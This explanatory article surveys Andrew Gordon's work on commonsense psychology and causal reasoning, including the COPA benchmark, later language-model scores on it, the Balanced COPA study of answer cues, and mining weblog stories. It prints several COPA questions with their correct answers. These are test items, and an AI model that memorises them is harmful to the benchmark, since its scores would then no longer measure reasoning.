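# Andrew Gordon's research on commonsense psychology and causal reasoning at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

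## Commonsense psychology and how Gordon came to study it

Commonsense psychology is the everyday theory by which people explain behaviour through beliefs, goals, plans and emotions. Someone who says a colleague left early because she wanted to beat the traffic is using it. Andrew S. Gordon, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), describes it on *The Commonsense Psychology Resource Page* as "the way people think they think". He works on giving machines this kind of understanding, along with the related ability to judge which everyday events plausibly cause which others.

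### Common sense as a problem for AI

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about the ordinary world and hardly anyone bothers to state. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) give the example of sticking a pin into a carrot and pulling it out, which leaves a hole in the carrot. If the next sentence is "it had a hole," grammar alone doesn't determine what "it" refers to, but readers know it means the carrot because they know about pins and carrots.

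The problem is almost as old as AI. In November 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, described a program called the advice taker, which people would be able to improve by telling it things. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) defined a program as having common sense if it worked out unprompted a wide enough range of the obvious consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. His example was a trip to the airport. The traveller is at his desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. McCarthy wrote these facts as short formulas, such as at(I, desk) and at(car, home), and added general rules. One rule was that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Others were that a person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and can drive between two places in a drivable area if the car is at the starting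 point and the person is at the car. The program should conclude from sixteen such premises that the traveller can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving, and should then prompt him to start walking.

Each premise is an axiom, a statement in formal logic that a reasoning program uses without proof. McCarthy had not yet built the program, and he left open how it would select the right sixteen premises from all its stored information.

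The car might also have a flat battery. Such possibilities make most everyday conclusions defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable given the known facts but new facts can overturn them. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Logicians have devised many systems that do allow it, but in 2015 Davis and Marcus still saw no comprehensive solution.

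Researchers took two approaches to supplying the knowledge. Some had experts write it out by hand. The largest such effort, Cyc, began in 1984 under Doug Lenat with a ten-year plan to encode what a reader needs to know to understand 400 encyclopedia articles. By 2012 its free version held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Others drew the knowledge from text. KnowItAll searched for phrases like "pianists such as" and classified the names that followed as pianists. NELL, which had been collecting facts from the web since 2010, had gathered 89 million candidates by January 2015 and rated about two million of them as high-confidence.

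Writing commonsense knowledge by hand suits subjects that need careful analysis, such as time, but it is slow and depends on specialists, who in Davis and Marcus's judgement kept returning to a few favourite puzzles. Text mining covers far more ground for less money, but the programs of that period mostly extracted classifications, such as the fact that a certain lake is a lake. Writers also tend to leave out what everyone knows. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, for example, but few writers mention this. When Gordon began, before large language models changed what a machine can get from text, the choice was between these two methods.

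The camps also had trouble comparing results because they had few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers used to compare systems. In *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012), Gordon and his co-authors attributed the slow progress of hand-written logic partly to this shortage of benchmarks and partly to the difficulty of writing theories broad enough to be useful. Gordon is unusual in having worked with both logic and text, since the two camps had little to do with each other.

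Researchers had made less progress on commonsense knowledge about people than on knowledge about time or physical change. Davis and Marcus give the example of the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer, Woltz, wakes to find his horse's severed head in his bed. Viewers understand immediately and without effort that Hagen, who arranged it, foresaw that Woltz would realise that Hagen meant him to realise that he could be killed just as easily. In 2015, more than a decade after Gordon's first book on commonsense psychology, also called folk psychology, Davis and Marcus reported that researchers had still barely touched large parts of it.

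### Heider and Simmel's film

Psychologists had studied the subject earlier. Fritz Heider trained in Graz, where, according to Malle and Ickes (2000), much of the research concerned sensation and perception, and he came to treat understanding other people as a problem of perception too. At Smith College, he and Marianne Simmel studied which features of a scene lead viewers to see behaviour in it, whether or not they judge that behaviour correctly. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), they made a film of about two and a half minutes that showed no faces or bodies, only cardboard shapes that they moved slightly between exposures.

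A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. The triangles strike each other repeatedly while the disc slips into the rectangle, and the large triangle goes in after it. The small triangle opens the flap, the disc comes out, and they circle each other outside. The large triangle gets out and follows them twice around the rectangle. The small triangle and the disc then leave the screen, and the large triangle hits the rectangle's walls until they break. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote of a "house", a fight and a chase, because they thought a purely geometrical account would be too hard to follow.

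They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arrives to meet a girl, who turns up with another man.

In a second experiment, 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers show how far viewers agree but not whether people do this spontaneously. Thirty-five called the large triangle something like aggressive or bullying, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. In one, a prisoner escapes his executioner,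 and in another, a husband and wife quarrel over a child. Viewers of the reversed film still saw the shapes as having minds, but agreement about what those minds wanted seems to have depended on the order and timing of the movements. Undergraduate women are a narrow sample for a claim about people in general, though the effect in the first group was so one-sided that sampling is unlikely to explain it.

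Heider later gave a full account of the everyday theory behind such stories in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). People apply this theory to much more than cartoons. Gordon and Hobbs (2017) point out in *Commonsense Psychology and Computers* that adults talk in the same way about companies with values and California's appetite for litigation, often with no particular person in mind.

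A machine that could tell the story of the triangles would need concepts such as fear, hiding and being thwarted. It was unclear how many such concepts the whole theory contains, and Gordon's first large project was in effect an attempt to count them.

### The strategy study

Andrew Gordon is Director for Interactive Narrative Research at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, according to the institute's profile, *Andrew Gordon*. He leads the Narrative Group, which studies how people experience, interpret and narrate the events of their lives, and is a research associate professor of computer science. The US Army has sponsored some of his work. The Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences paid for part of the early work on putting commonsense psychology into logic, and Gordon led UrbanSim, a game-based project for training Army commanders in stability and counterinsurgency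 operations. He had first reported the strategy study from an IBM laboratory, before he joined USC in 2001.

Gordon uses "strategy" to mean an abstract pattern of planning that people recognise across different situations. He collected 372 strategies in ten fields from books, interviews with practitioners and introspection (Gordon, 2001, *Strategies in Analogous Planning Cases*). Machiavelli's *The Prince* supplied 60 and Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* 45. Business supplied the most, 62, and the counting of objects the fewest, 20. The remaining fields were education, science, personal relationships, musical performance, animal behaviour and immunology. The last two fit the collection, even though a virus does not plan, because Gordon was interested in how people describe behaviour. People describe cells and cowbirds as planners, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers described triangles as lovers.

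He then wrote a definition of each strategy, meant to fit every instance of it and nothing else. He wrote these in a regular English that he called preformal, which was stricter than ordinary prose but looser than logic. He could not have defined all 372 strategies in logic.

The pop quiz, a teacher's unannounced test, is an example, defined without reference to schools. A planner wants another agent to acquire some knowledge, and the plan relies on the agent carrying out steps (the homework) that the planner does not observe. The planner envisions the threat that the agent will skip these steps because they serve none of the agent's own goals. So the planner schedules events at random times, and at each one asks the agent to do something that will succeed only if the agent has carried out the earlier steps. Failure will damage a goal the agent does have. The planner also rules out any plan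 that would let the agent know the times in advance.

Gordon capitalised and italicised every word or phrase that stood for a planning concept, such as "Envisions a threat", "Scheduling" and "Planning constraint", so that software could extract them. The definitions contained 8,844 occurrences in total. After he removed duplicates and merged synonyms and inflected forms, the 2001 count was 974 distinct terms. Hobbs and Gordon give a later figure of 988 in *Toward a Large-scale Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology for Metacognition*, taken from Gordon's book *Strategy Representation* (2004).

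Gordon sorted the terms into 48 areas. Eight of these, with 189 concepts, covered topics already familiar in AI research, such as time, space and sets. Another ten, with 164 concepts, dealt with agents and their interactions, including resources, organisations and communication. The other 30 areas held 635 concepts, nearly two thirds of the total, and concerned mental states and processes such as goals, explanations, expectations, decisions, memory and monitoring one's own plans. AI planning programs of the time worked mainly with a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, and did not represent most of what Gordon needed to describe a pop quiz.

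### What a list of concepts can establish

Gordon uses analogy to argue that these definitions are evidence about how people think. In 1941 Stalin ordered retreating Ukrainians to destroy grain, fuel and machinery before the German army could take them. Fifty years later Saddam Hussein, under attack in Kuwait, blew up its oil wells. People readily see the same strategy in both cases, with Hussein in Stalin's role. The leading theories of analogy hold that people match two cases by their shared structure of relations, pairing each item in one with at most one item in the other. Gordon argues that if people stored only the outward events, Iraq would match Germany about as well, since both had invaded a neighbour. The match with Stalin becomes compelling once the stored version includes each man's reasoning that an adversary would seize and use a resource unless it was destroyed first. On this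 argument, the planning concepts are part of how people represent the cases, and a careful definition of the strategy reveals them.

Gordon makes a good argument against thin accounts of how people understand stories. Researchers studying analogy had used a fable about a hawk named Karla. A hunter shoots at Karla and misses because his arrow has no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The researchers' formal version had a dozen statements, and only one, a vague "realizing", described Karla's reasoning. Gordon's version includes the future attack she imagines, her expectation that the gift will end the hostility, and the risk that the hunter will take the feathers and shoot her anyway. It is hard to see why the fable would be worth telling without these.

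Gordon also concluded that the belief-desire-intention models common in AI were too simple to describe what people actually believe about minds. These models represent an agent with a handful of mental concepts so that theorems about the agent can still be proved, a simplification he accepted for engineering.

The argument gives much weaker support to any particular item on the list. It depends on the theories of analogy being right, and it cannot show that people divide the mind into the same concepts as Gordon's vocabulary does. The list also depended heavily on his judgement. A random tax audit, for instance, works on nearly the same principle as a pop quiz, but it falls outside his definition because a tax office is not trying to teach anyone. Another analyst might well have defined the strategy differently and ended up with different terms.

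The collection was not a representative sample of human planning, and Gordon did not present it as one. More than a quarter of it came from two books on ruling and war. He was still finding new concepts when he stopped, though more slowly, so the total suggests the scale of the vocabulary but is not a complete count. The 2001 count included only three terms for memory and seven for emotion. These low numbers reflect how seldom the strategies depend on memory or emotion, and are not a good measure of how much people know about either. Hobbs and Gordon noticed that the list had a term for the violation of an expectation but none for its confirmation.

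To correct these faults, the group collected as many English expressions as it could find for the concepts in the 30 psychological areas from 2002 to 2004. It added concepts that English expressed but the list lacked, and merged those that speakers did not distinguish. The number of concepts fell from 635 to 528, a large enough drop to suggest that the 30 areas are a more reliable result than the number of concepts in them.

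Even a perfect list of concepts would leave out the inferences, which are the harder half of the work. It would include "threat" and "goal" but no rule about what a person who sees a threat to a goal will do next. In *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon therefore use the 528 concepts to define what a theory must cover, and write the axioms separately. At the time of that paper, they had completed theories for 14 of the 30 areas. They say the theory is meant to capture what people ordinarily believe about memory, for example, and will not predict how well anyone remembers. A machine that deals with people would need to know these beliefs even if they are wrong.

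The institute announced Gordon's first book in November 2003, in *Dr. Andrew S. Gordon publishes his first book*, although the book is dated 2004. By then he was already working on the logical theory with Jerry Hobbs, a researcher at USC's Information Sciences Institute. They presented its first part, on memory, in 2003 and published the whole theory as a book in 2017. Gordon was using personal stories from weblogs as a source of causal knowledge by 2010, when Gerber, Gordon and Sagae published *Open-domain Commonsense Reasoning Using Discourse Relations from a Corpus of Weblog Stories*. COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning, followed in 2011.

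## COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a benchmark of 1,000 two-choice questions about the causes and effects of everyday events. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Gordon presented it in March 2011 at a Stanford symposium on logical approaches to common sense. The symposium's proceedings also list a paper by Gordon and Hobbs on the everyday theory of how mind and body interact, and Hector Levesque's Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. COPA's questions are in plain English, so researchers can use them to compare a program built on axioms with one built on word counts.

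### How the questions work

In one question the premise is "The man broke his toe," and the task is to choose the cause. The alternatives are that he got a hole in his sock and that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Half of the questions are about causes, like this one, and half are about effects.

People choose the hammer because it is the more plausible of the two causes, but the premise doesn't prove that there was a hammer. The man may have kicked a door. The answer is therefore a defeasible inference. Older tests of textual entailment used a stricter standard, which was whether the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another.

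The two-choice format is a compromise, because a computer can't easily mark everything a reader might imagine. Someone who reads that a man lost his balance on a ladder may wonder how high up he was, whether he was drunk and what happened to him next. In *SemEval 2012 Task 7*, Gordon and his co-authors offered a choice between two sentences as a proxy for such thoughts. A computer can mark that choice, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

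Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012) report in *UTDHLT* that the topics came at random from a set of personal stories from weblogs and from the subject terms in a Library of Congress thesaurus for cataloguing pictures. Random topics made it harder for the writers to fill the test with favourite puzzles, a habit that Davis and Marcus criticised in hand-written work.

Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, describe how to write a question. The writer thinks of two events with a clear causal link and makes one the premise and the other the right answer. The writer then adds a wrong alternative that is related to the premise, or happens around the same time, but isn't an obvious cause or effect of it. This last step is the difficult one. In the question about the man who broke his toe, both alternatives involve feet: he dropped a hammer on his foot, or he got a hole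 in his sock. If the wrong alternative were about a bank loan, a program could find the right answer just because toes and feet appear in the same texts. In another question a man closes his umbrella, and the alternatives are that he got out of the car and that he approached the building. Umbrellas go with both, but getting out of a car is a reason to open one, so the right answer is that he approached the building.

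Two raters then answered all 1,000 questions. Their agreement was 0.965 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. They disagreed on 26 questions, which the researchers replaced with new ones on which the raters agreed. Later figures for human performance, at 99% or 100%, are therefore high partly because the questions that divided the raters had been removed. These figures confirm that the questions are clear, but they are little evidence of how well people reason about causes in general.

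The authors randomly divided the questions into 500 for development and 500 for testing, and deliberately supplied no training set. A competitor with a large set of solved examples can do well by choosing a good learning algorithm, but COPA's competitors have to find another source of causal knowledge and a way to apply it. The test questions were freely available too. On the benchmark's official page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Gordon relies on competitors' honesty and warns them that misconduct "can ruin your career, so obey the rules."

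### One team at SemEval-2012

COPA was Task 7 in the 2012 edition of SemEval, a series of workshops in which teams compete on shared language tasks. Several groups registered, but only Goodwin and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas submitted results.

Their first program used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. It is defined as PMI(x; y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], where p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y near each other, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each one at all. The program applied PMI to pairs of words in 8.4 million documents, mostly news, and counted two pairs as near if they fell within 100 words. In one question, the premise was that a girl wanted to wear earrings, and the alternatives were that she got her ears pierced or got a tattoo. The strongest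 link to the piercing was between "wear earrings" and "pierced ears", which scored −10.9. The strongest link to the tattoo scored −12.8, so the program correctly chose the piercing.

The second program added three measures. It counted how often grammatical patterns such as "X causes Y" linked words from the two sentences, and found 15 links from "won" to "rich" and five from "won" to "owed". It also compared the positive or negative tone of the sentences, and measured how often one event preceded another in the news. The team used the 500 development questions to train a classifier that combined all four measures.

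The first program scored 61.8% and the second 63.4%, a gain of eight questions out of 500 that could easily be chance (p = 0.411). One of the team's examples suggests why the extra measures helped so little. A dog barked, and the program had to choose whether the cause was a cat lounging on the couch or a knock sounding at the door. "Lounge" and "knock" had almost the same link to "bark", at 5.6 and 5.8. The program chose the knock because it added up the links for each alternative, and "sound" contributed another 5.3. Adding up links in this way would also have favoured a longer wrong answer.

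A method using word counts from weblog stories had already reached 65.4%, which was not significantly better. Gordon and his co-authors found the results "somewhat discouraging" and doubted that anyone could readily extract the necessary knowledge from large collections of text. They thought even a program that identified every causal link in a huge collection of stories would probably do worse than people. To do better, a program might have to treat each premise as a new situation and work out a wide range of possible causes and consequences, as logical reasoning systems do.

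The organisers were right to doubt counts of nearby words, since the best system of that kind reached only about 71% in 2017. But later gains also came from text. Language models, which learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text, eventually came close to the human score with no hand-written axioms and no separate reasoning program. This is strong evidence against the organisers' doubt that the knowledge could come from text. Their account of what a reader does may still be correct, because a language model could be working out consequences internally, but a score on two-choice questions can't show whether it is.

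### SuperGLUE and the scores of 2019

By July 2019, the best program had scored 88.4 on GLUE, a widely used set of nine language tasks, surpassing the human score of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) presented a harder successor in *SuperGLUE*. They invited proposals from other researchers, received about 30 and kept eight tasks. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current programs could not, with a simple format, automatic scoring and public training data.

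COPA met all of these conditions except the last, so Wang and colleagues used 400 of the development questions for training and the other 100 for tuning, and left the 500 test questions unchanged. Goodwin and colleagues had already trained on the development questions, but now everyone who used SuperGLUE did. A program could learn from the questions themselves, which Gordon and his co-authors had tried to avoid.

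The main baseline was BERT, a language model from Google that researchers could adapt to a task with a small number of solved examples. It scored 70.6%. Training it first on SWAG, a larger set of questions about what happens next in a scene, raised its score to 73.8%. The paper's text reports a gain of 8 points, but the scores in its results differ by only 3.2. Crowd workers who answered a sample of the questions got all of them right.

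Other accounts put the best score for 2019 at almost 85%. This refers to 84.4%, the best outside result Wang and colleagues knew of in May, which they credit to *SocialIQA* by Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019). Sap and colleagues wrote 38,000 questions about social situations with the help of crowd workers, such as how someone feels after winning at arm wrestling, and trained BERT on them before training it on COPA. A later version of their paper gives 83.4% for the best run and 80.1% for the average, compared with 80.8% and 75.0% for BERT without the social questions. Because the model had only 500 COPA examples to learn from, its score could vary by several points between runs, so the best run overstates its typical performance.

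Using SWAG instead of the social questions gave 76.2%. Sap and colleagues concluded that knowledge about people and their emotions helped, in addition to the number of examples. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the conclusion is plausible because COPA drew many of its topics from personal stories.

Later in 2019 RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, reached 90.6%. An independent replication averaged 87.7% over three runs.

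### Answering without the premise

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), who suspected that the models were not doing the task at all, carried out the replication. Their paper's title, *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, refers to a horse that seemed to perform mental tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements. A language model could similarly be responding to a superficial cue, a pattern in the wording that gives away the right answer.

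RoBERTa averaged 59.6% when it was trained on the alternatives alone. It should have scored 50%, because without the premise there is no way to tell whether a hammer or a hole in a sock is the better answer.

They traced the excess to small words. In 106 of the 500 development questions, "a" appeared in one alternative but not the other, and 57.5% of the time it was in the right one. For "was" the figure was 61.8%, while "the" appeared more often in the wrong one. These imbalances are modest, and for "a" the excess is only about eight questions, which could arise by chance in a set this small. The score of 59.6% is better evidence of a problem, because it shows that something the model learned from one half of COPA also worked on the other half. The model may have learned something other than a single word, such as a tendency for right answers to describe more ordinary events.

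Kavumba and colleagues then split the test questions into 190 easy ones, which the model had answered correctly without the premise in all three runs, and 310 hard ones. Given the premise, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones. The best word-count system, which was not trained on COPA, scored 75.3% and 69.0%. So most of BERT's advantage over this much cruder method came from questions that a model could answer without the premise.

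To make the cues useless, five fluent English speakers wrote a mirror image of every development question, keeping both alternatives but changing the premise so that the wrong one became right. In the mirrored version of the broken-toe question, the premise is that the man hid his feet, and the hole in his sock is now the cause. Every alternative in the resulting set, Balanced COPA, is right once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives is a clue to the right answer. Mirroring made some questions trickier. In one, a person receives "someone's package" instead of "a package", a difference that is easy to miss, and so takes it to the post office. By majority vote, crowd workers got 97% of a sample from Balanced COPA right, compared with 100% for the originals.

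Kavumba and colleagues retrained both models on Balanced COPA and tested them again on the original test questions.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original (500) | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced (1,000) | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original (500) | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (1,000) | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

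BERT lost its advantage on the easy questions but still scored above chance. On a test of argument comprehension, by contrast, other researchers had found that it did no better than guessing once they removed the cues. RoBERTa improved slightly overall. Kavumba and colleagues concluded that BERT had relied on the cues when they were present but could learn the task to some extent without them, and that RoBERTa was a real advance.

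The second conclusion is well supported, because RoBERTa beat every earlier system on the hard questions even with the original training set. Retraining on Balanced COPA improved scores on the hard questions, but the extra examples may explain much of that gain. Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as the original, and when the researchers used only half of it, BERT scored 72.8% on the hard questions and RoBERTa 85.4%, almost the same as with the original training set. The gap between easy and hard questions was still narrower with half the data, which is better evidence that the models had stopped relying on the cues.

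The weakness may also have come less from COPA's questions than from training on them. Kavumba and colleagues tested BERT without training it on COPA, using it only to predict which sentence was more likely to follow the other. The model therefore couldn't have learned to exploit the habits of COPA's writers, and its smaller version scored 66.2% on the easy questions and 66.7% on the hard ones.

Researchers kept using the benchmark despite the criticism. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) calls it the most common one for evaluating models of commonsense reasoning. XCOPA extended it to 11 languages. Gordon had already reused COPA's two-choice form in Triangle-COPA, a set of 100 questions about animated shapes like those in Heider and Simmel's film.

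### Language models as test-writers

Roemmele and Gordon returned to COPA in 2024, testing eleven language models whose weights anyone could download. They gave each model four solved questions before each of the 500 test questions. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023, scored 97.6%. Size alone did not determine the results, since the smallest model, Phi-2, scored 90.2% and the largest, BLOOM-176B, scored 57.6%. Roemmele and Gordon expected the test to be outdated soon. Far stronger models have since come out, so these scores are now of historical interest.

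Four examples are too few to teach a model that "a" tends to appear in right answers, so the objection about cues is weaker here than it was for BERT. Memorisation was a bigger worry, because the test questions had been online since 2011 and a model might have seen them, with their answers, during training.

Roemmele and Gordon could test this because they had also asked the models to write questions. Each model was given three examples at a time and produced nearly 1,000 questions, of which the researchers checked a sample of 300. A question counted as valid if an expert and then two outside raters all chose the answer that the model had marked as correct. The share of valid questions ranged from 10% for BLOOM-7B to 46% for Llama 2 70B. Some invalid questions made no sense, such as one in which a woman contracted polio because she ate ice cream. Others had two good answers, such as one that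 offered vomiting and an unusual stomach ache as alternative effects of eating mouldy bread.

The models then answered 908 of the valid questions. Llama 2 70B got 98.6% right, and the models that had done well on the original test did well again. They could not have memorised these answers, so a leaked test set is unlikely to be the main reason for their high scores.

But the new questions were also easier. Every model except BLOOM-7B scored between 1 and about 11 points higher on them than on the originals. One of COPA's original authors judged whether the valid questions were good enough to join the benchmark, and accepted 62% of those written by Llama 2 70B. One rejected question gave two possible reasons for a woman's arrest, that she stole something or that she was a zombie, so a model could answer it correctly without knowing much about causes.

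It is harder to say whether even the original questions require causal reasoning. Kavumba and colleagues overstated the case when they inferred from the success of word counts that association was enough for most of COPA. Word counts still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and the wrong alternatives were meant to defeat them. But a large language model can learn much subtler associations, and nobody has clearly distinguished these from knowledge that dropped hammers break toes. COPA also tests only one familiar causal link at a time. A perfect score would be good evidence that a model knows many such links, but weak evidence that it could follow a long chain of causes or predict the effect of an unfamiliar action.

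In 2012 the organisers used a choice between two sentences as a proxy for imagination. The writing experiment tests imagination more directly, because a model has to think of a cause or effect itself, and then of something related that is neither. The human authors had to replace only 26 of their 1,000 questions after the raters' check, while more than half of Llama 2 70B's failed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people had guidelines and the model had three examples. Still, the model almost always recognised the better answer to a question but often could not write a question that had one.

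## Personal stories from weblogs as a source of causal knowledge

Gordon looked for everyday causal knowledge in weblogs, the online diaries that millions of people kept in the 2000s. Someone writing about her day might mention that she missed the bus because she couldn't find her keys. Encyclopedias don't record events like this, and few newspapers would print them. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Canadian Newspapers Feature Andrew Gordon's Blog Mining Research* (2010), Gordon believed that this "narration of the mundane" was the best way to teach computers common sense. He wanted to archive every personal story posted in English.

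Like other writers, bloggers leave out what everyone knows, such as the fact that a bus doesn't wait for late passengers. Collecting causal knowledge from their stories could work only if they left out less than other writers do, or if there were so many bloggers that one would mention what another skipped.

### Finding the stories

In 2007, Gordon, Cao and Swanson reported in *Automated Story Capture From Internet Weblogs* that stories made up 17% of the text in a random sample of 100 weblogs. There were about 70 million weblogs at the time, so they estimated that the web held 23.8 billion words of stories. The uses they had in mind were mainly training and knowledge management, where few projects had even a thousand stories to work with.

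Nobody could sort that much text by hand, so they trained programs to do it. A program's precision is the share of the passages it labels as stories that are stories, and its recall is the share of all the stories that it finds. Their most precise program reached 50%, but for their large collection they used one with a precision of 30% because its recall was 83%. Over 373 days they ran it on 3.4 million posts and extracted 1.06 billion words. If its precision was no better there than in testing, about two thirds of that text wasn't stories.

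Gordon and Reid Swanson made a new estimate in 2009 with a more exact definition. A personal story had to describe a specific series of causally related past events, lasting minutes, hours or days, in which the writer or a close associate took part. This excludes recipes, reviews and accounts of much longer periods, such as a ten-year marriage. By this definition, about 5% of non-spam English posts are stories. The earlier figure of 17% was a share of the text rather than of posts, and many stories are probably short passages in posts about something else.

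The posts came from a collection of 44 million posts from August and September 2008, which Java and Soboroff (2009) describe in *The ICWSM 2009 Spinn3r Dataset*. Gordon's group labelled 5,002 random posts by hand, according to *Portuguese Personal Story Analysis and Detection in Blogs*, a later study of the same problem. They used these to train a linear classifier, which gives a positive or negative weight to each word and short sequence of words, and labels a post as a story if its total weight is high enough. On posts not used in training, the classifier had a precision of 75%. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55, so it must have missed more than half of the stories.

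The classifier labeled 960,098 posts as stories, perhaps 240,000 of them wrongly. The group later applied the same method to 621 million English posts from 2010 and collected 10.4 million stories. That is 1.7% of the posts. A share well below 5% is expected, because the classifier misses many stories and the collection may include spam. A 2013 study listed on the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Publications* page applied the approach to over half a million Chinese posts and found more than 64,000 personal narratives, with accuracy similar to that in English.

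### Extracting causal relations with a parser

Gerber and colleagues first looked for causes that the writers had stated. They used a discourse parser, which they had trained on news articles, to divide each text into clauses and label how the clauses were related, for instance as cause and result. In the first story collection, it found 2.2 million causal relations and 220,000 cases of one event simply coming before another.

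One of the researchers checked the parser's output and found that only about a third of the relations were correct. The output also had ten causal relations for every one of simple precedence, a far higher ratio than in the 100 stories the researchers had labelled themselves, where they found 770 causal relations and 1,009 of precedence.

They then used the extracted relations to predict causes and effects. Given a sentence, their program searched for similar clauses and returned the causes or effects the parser had linked to them. For "John traveled the world", the best match was "traveling the world", and the effect linked to it was "to murder". The program did better when it favoured answers that resembled the other candidates. On 265 sentences from five stories, this and a further adjustment raised its accuracy from 10% to 17%.

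One researcher judged these answers, requiring them to fit the whole story as well as the sentence. The program continued "I didn't even need a jacket" with "until I got there", which sounds reasonable, but the rest of the story showed that the day was warm and the writer never needed one. The program retrieved its clauses from other people's stories and could not check them against this one.

### How word counts choose an answer

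Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, used COPA to compare ways of extracting causal information from the stories. Their four experiments tested statistical methods and information retrieval methods, which search a collection for relevant text. One of the simplest methods, pointwise mutual information (PMI) between single words, performed best.

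With counts instead of probabilities, the formula for PMI is

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [N × n(x, y) / (n(x) × n(y))]

where N is the number of passages in the collection, n(x) and n(y) are the numbers that contain each word, and n(x, y) is the number that contain both. A score of 0 means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each further point means twice as often.

In one sample question on Gordon's COPA page, the premise is "I tipped the bottle" and the task is to choose whether the liquid in the bottle froze or poured out as a result. Both alternatives contain "liquid" and "bottle", so the choice depends mainly on "froze" and "poured".

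The counts in this example are invented. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 passages of 25 words, and "tipped" appears in 1,000 of them, "bottle" in 2,000, "froze" in 2,000 and "poured" in 4,000. By chance, "tipped" and "froze" should appear together in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 passages.

| Word pair | Passages with both (invented) | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| tipped, froze | 2 | 2 | 0 |
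| bottle, froze | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| tipped, poured | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| bottle, poured | 128 | 8 | 4 |

The average is 0.5 for "froze" and 3.5 for "poured", so the system correctly chooses the second alternative. Averaging also avoids favouring longer alternatives.

The real system also used word order, as Luo, Sha and colleagues explain in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (2016). People usually tell a story in the order in which things happened, so if one word regularly comes before another, the first is more likely to describe a cause and the second its effect. Word order can mislead, because some events regularly follow others without being caused by them, as breakfast follows a shower, and because a sentence such as "I was late because the train broke down" puts the effect first.

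Luo and colleagues use another COPA question to show how word co-occurrence can mislead. Someone knocks on a neighbour's door, and the possible answers are that the neighbour invites him in or leaves the house. "Knock" and "invite" often occur together because knocking leads to invitations. "Door" and "house" also often occur together, but only because houses have doors, and this counts in favour of the wrong answer. More text would make the count for "door" and "house" more precise but no less misleading. Words can also occur together because they share a cause, as "umbrella" and "wet" do because of rain.

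### The kind of text and the amount

In *SemEval 2012 Task 7*, Gordon and his co-authors compared the results of the same PMI method on different text collections, including Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The method counts two words as occurring together if they fall within a set distance of each other, called the window.

| Collection | Amount of text | Window | COPA test score |
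|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 16 GB | 5 words | 58.8% |
| Nearly 1 million stories | 1.9 GB | 25 words | 65.2% |
| 10.4 million stories | 37 GB | 25 words | 65.4% |

The first story collection gave 32 more right answers out of 500 than the books did, with about an eighth as much text. The second collection had more than ten times as many stories as the first but gave only one more right answer. Gordon and his co-authors concluded that the improvement over the books came entirely from how closely COPA's questions match what people write about in weblogs.

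The tiny gain from the larger collection is good evidence that adding more stories would barely improve this method. A million stories probably gave reliable counts for most of the common words in COPA, and collecting more couldn't fix the problem with doors and houses.

The comparison with books is less certain. A difference of 6.4 points on 500 questions is about twice the standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The stories also had an advantage, because many of COPA's topics came from weblog stories. Even so, the stories did not score significantly higher than the news articles that Goodwin and colleagues used. The results support using stories to answer COPA questions, but they are weaker evidence that stories contain more causal knowledge than other kinds of text.

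### Counting only stated causes

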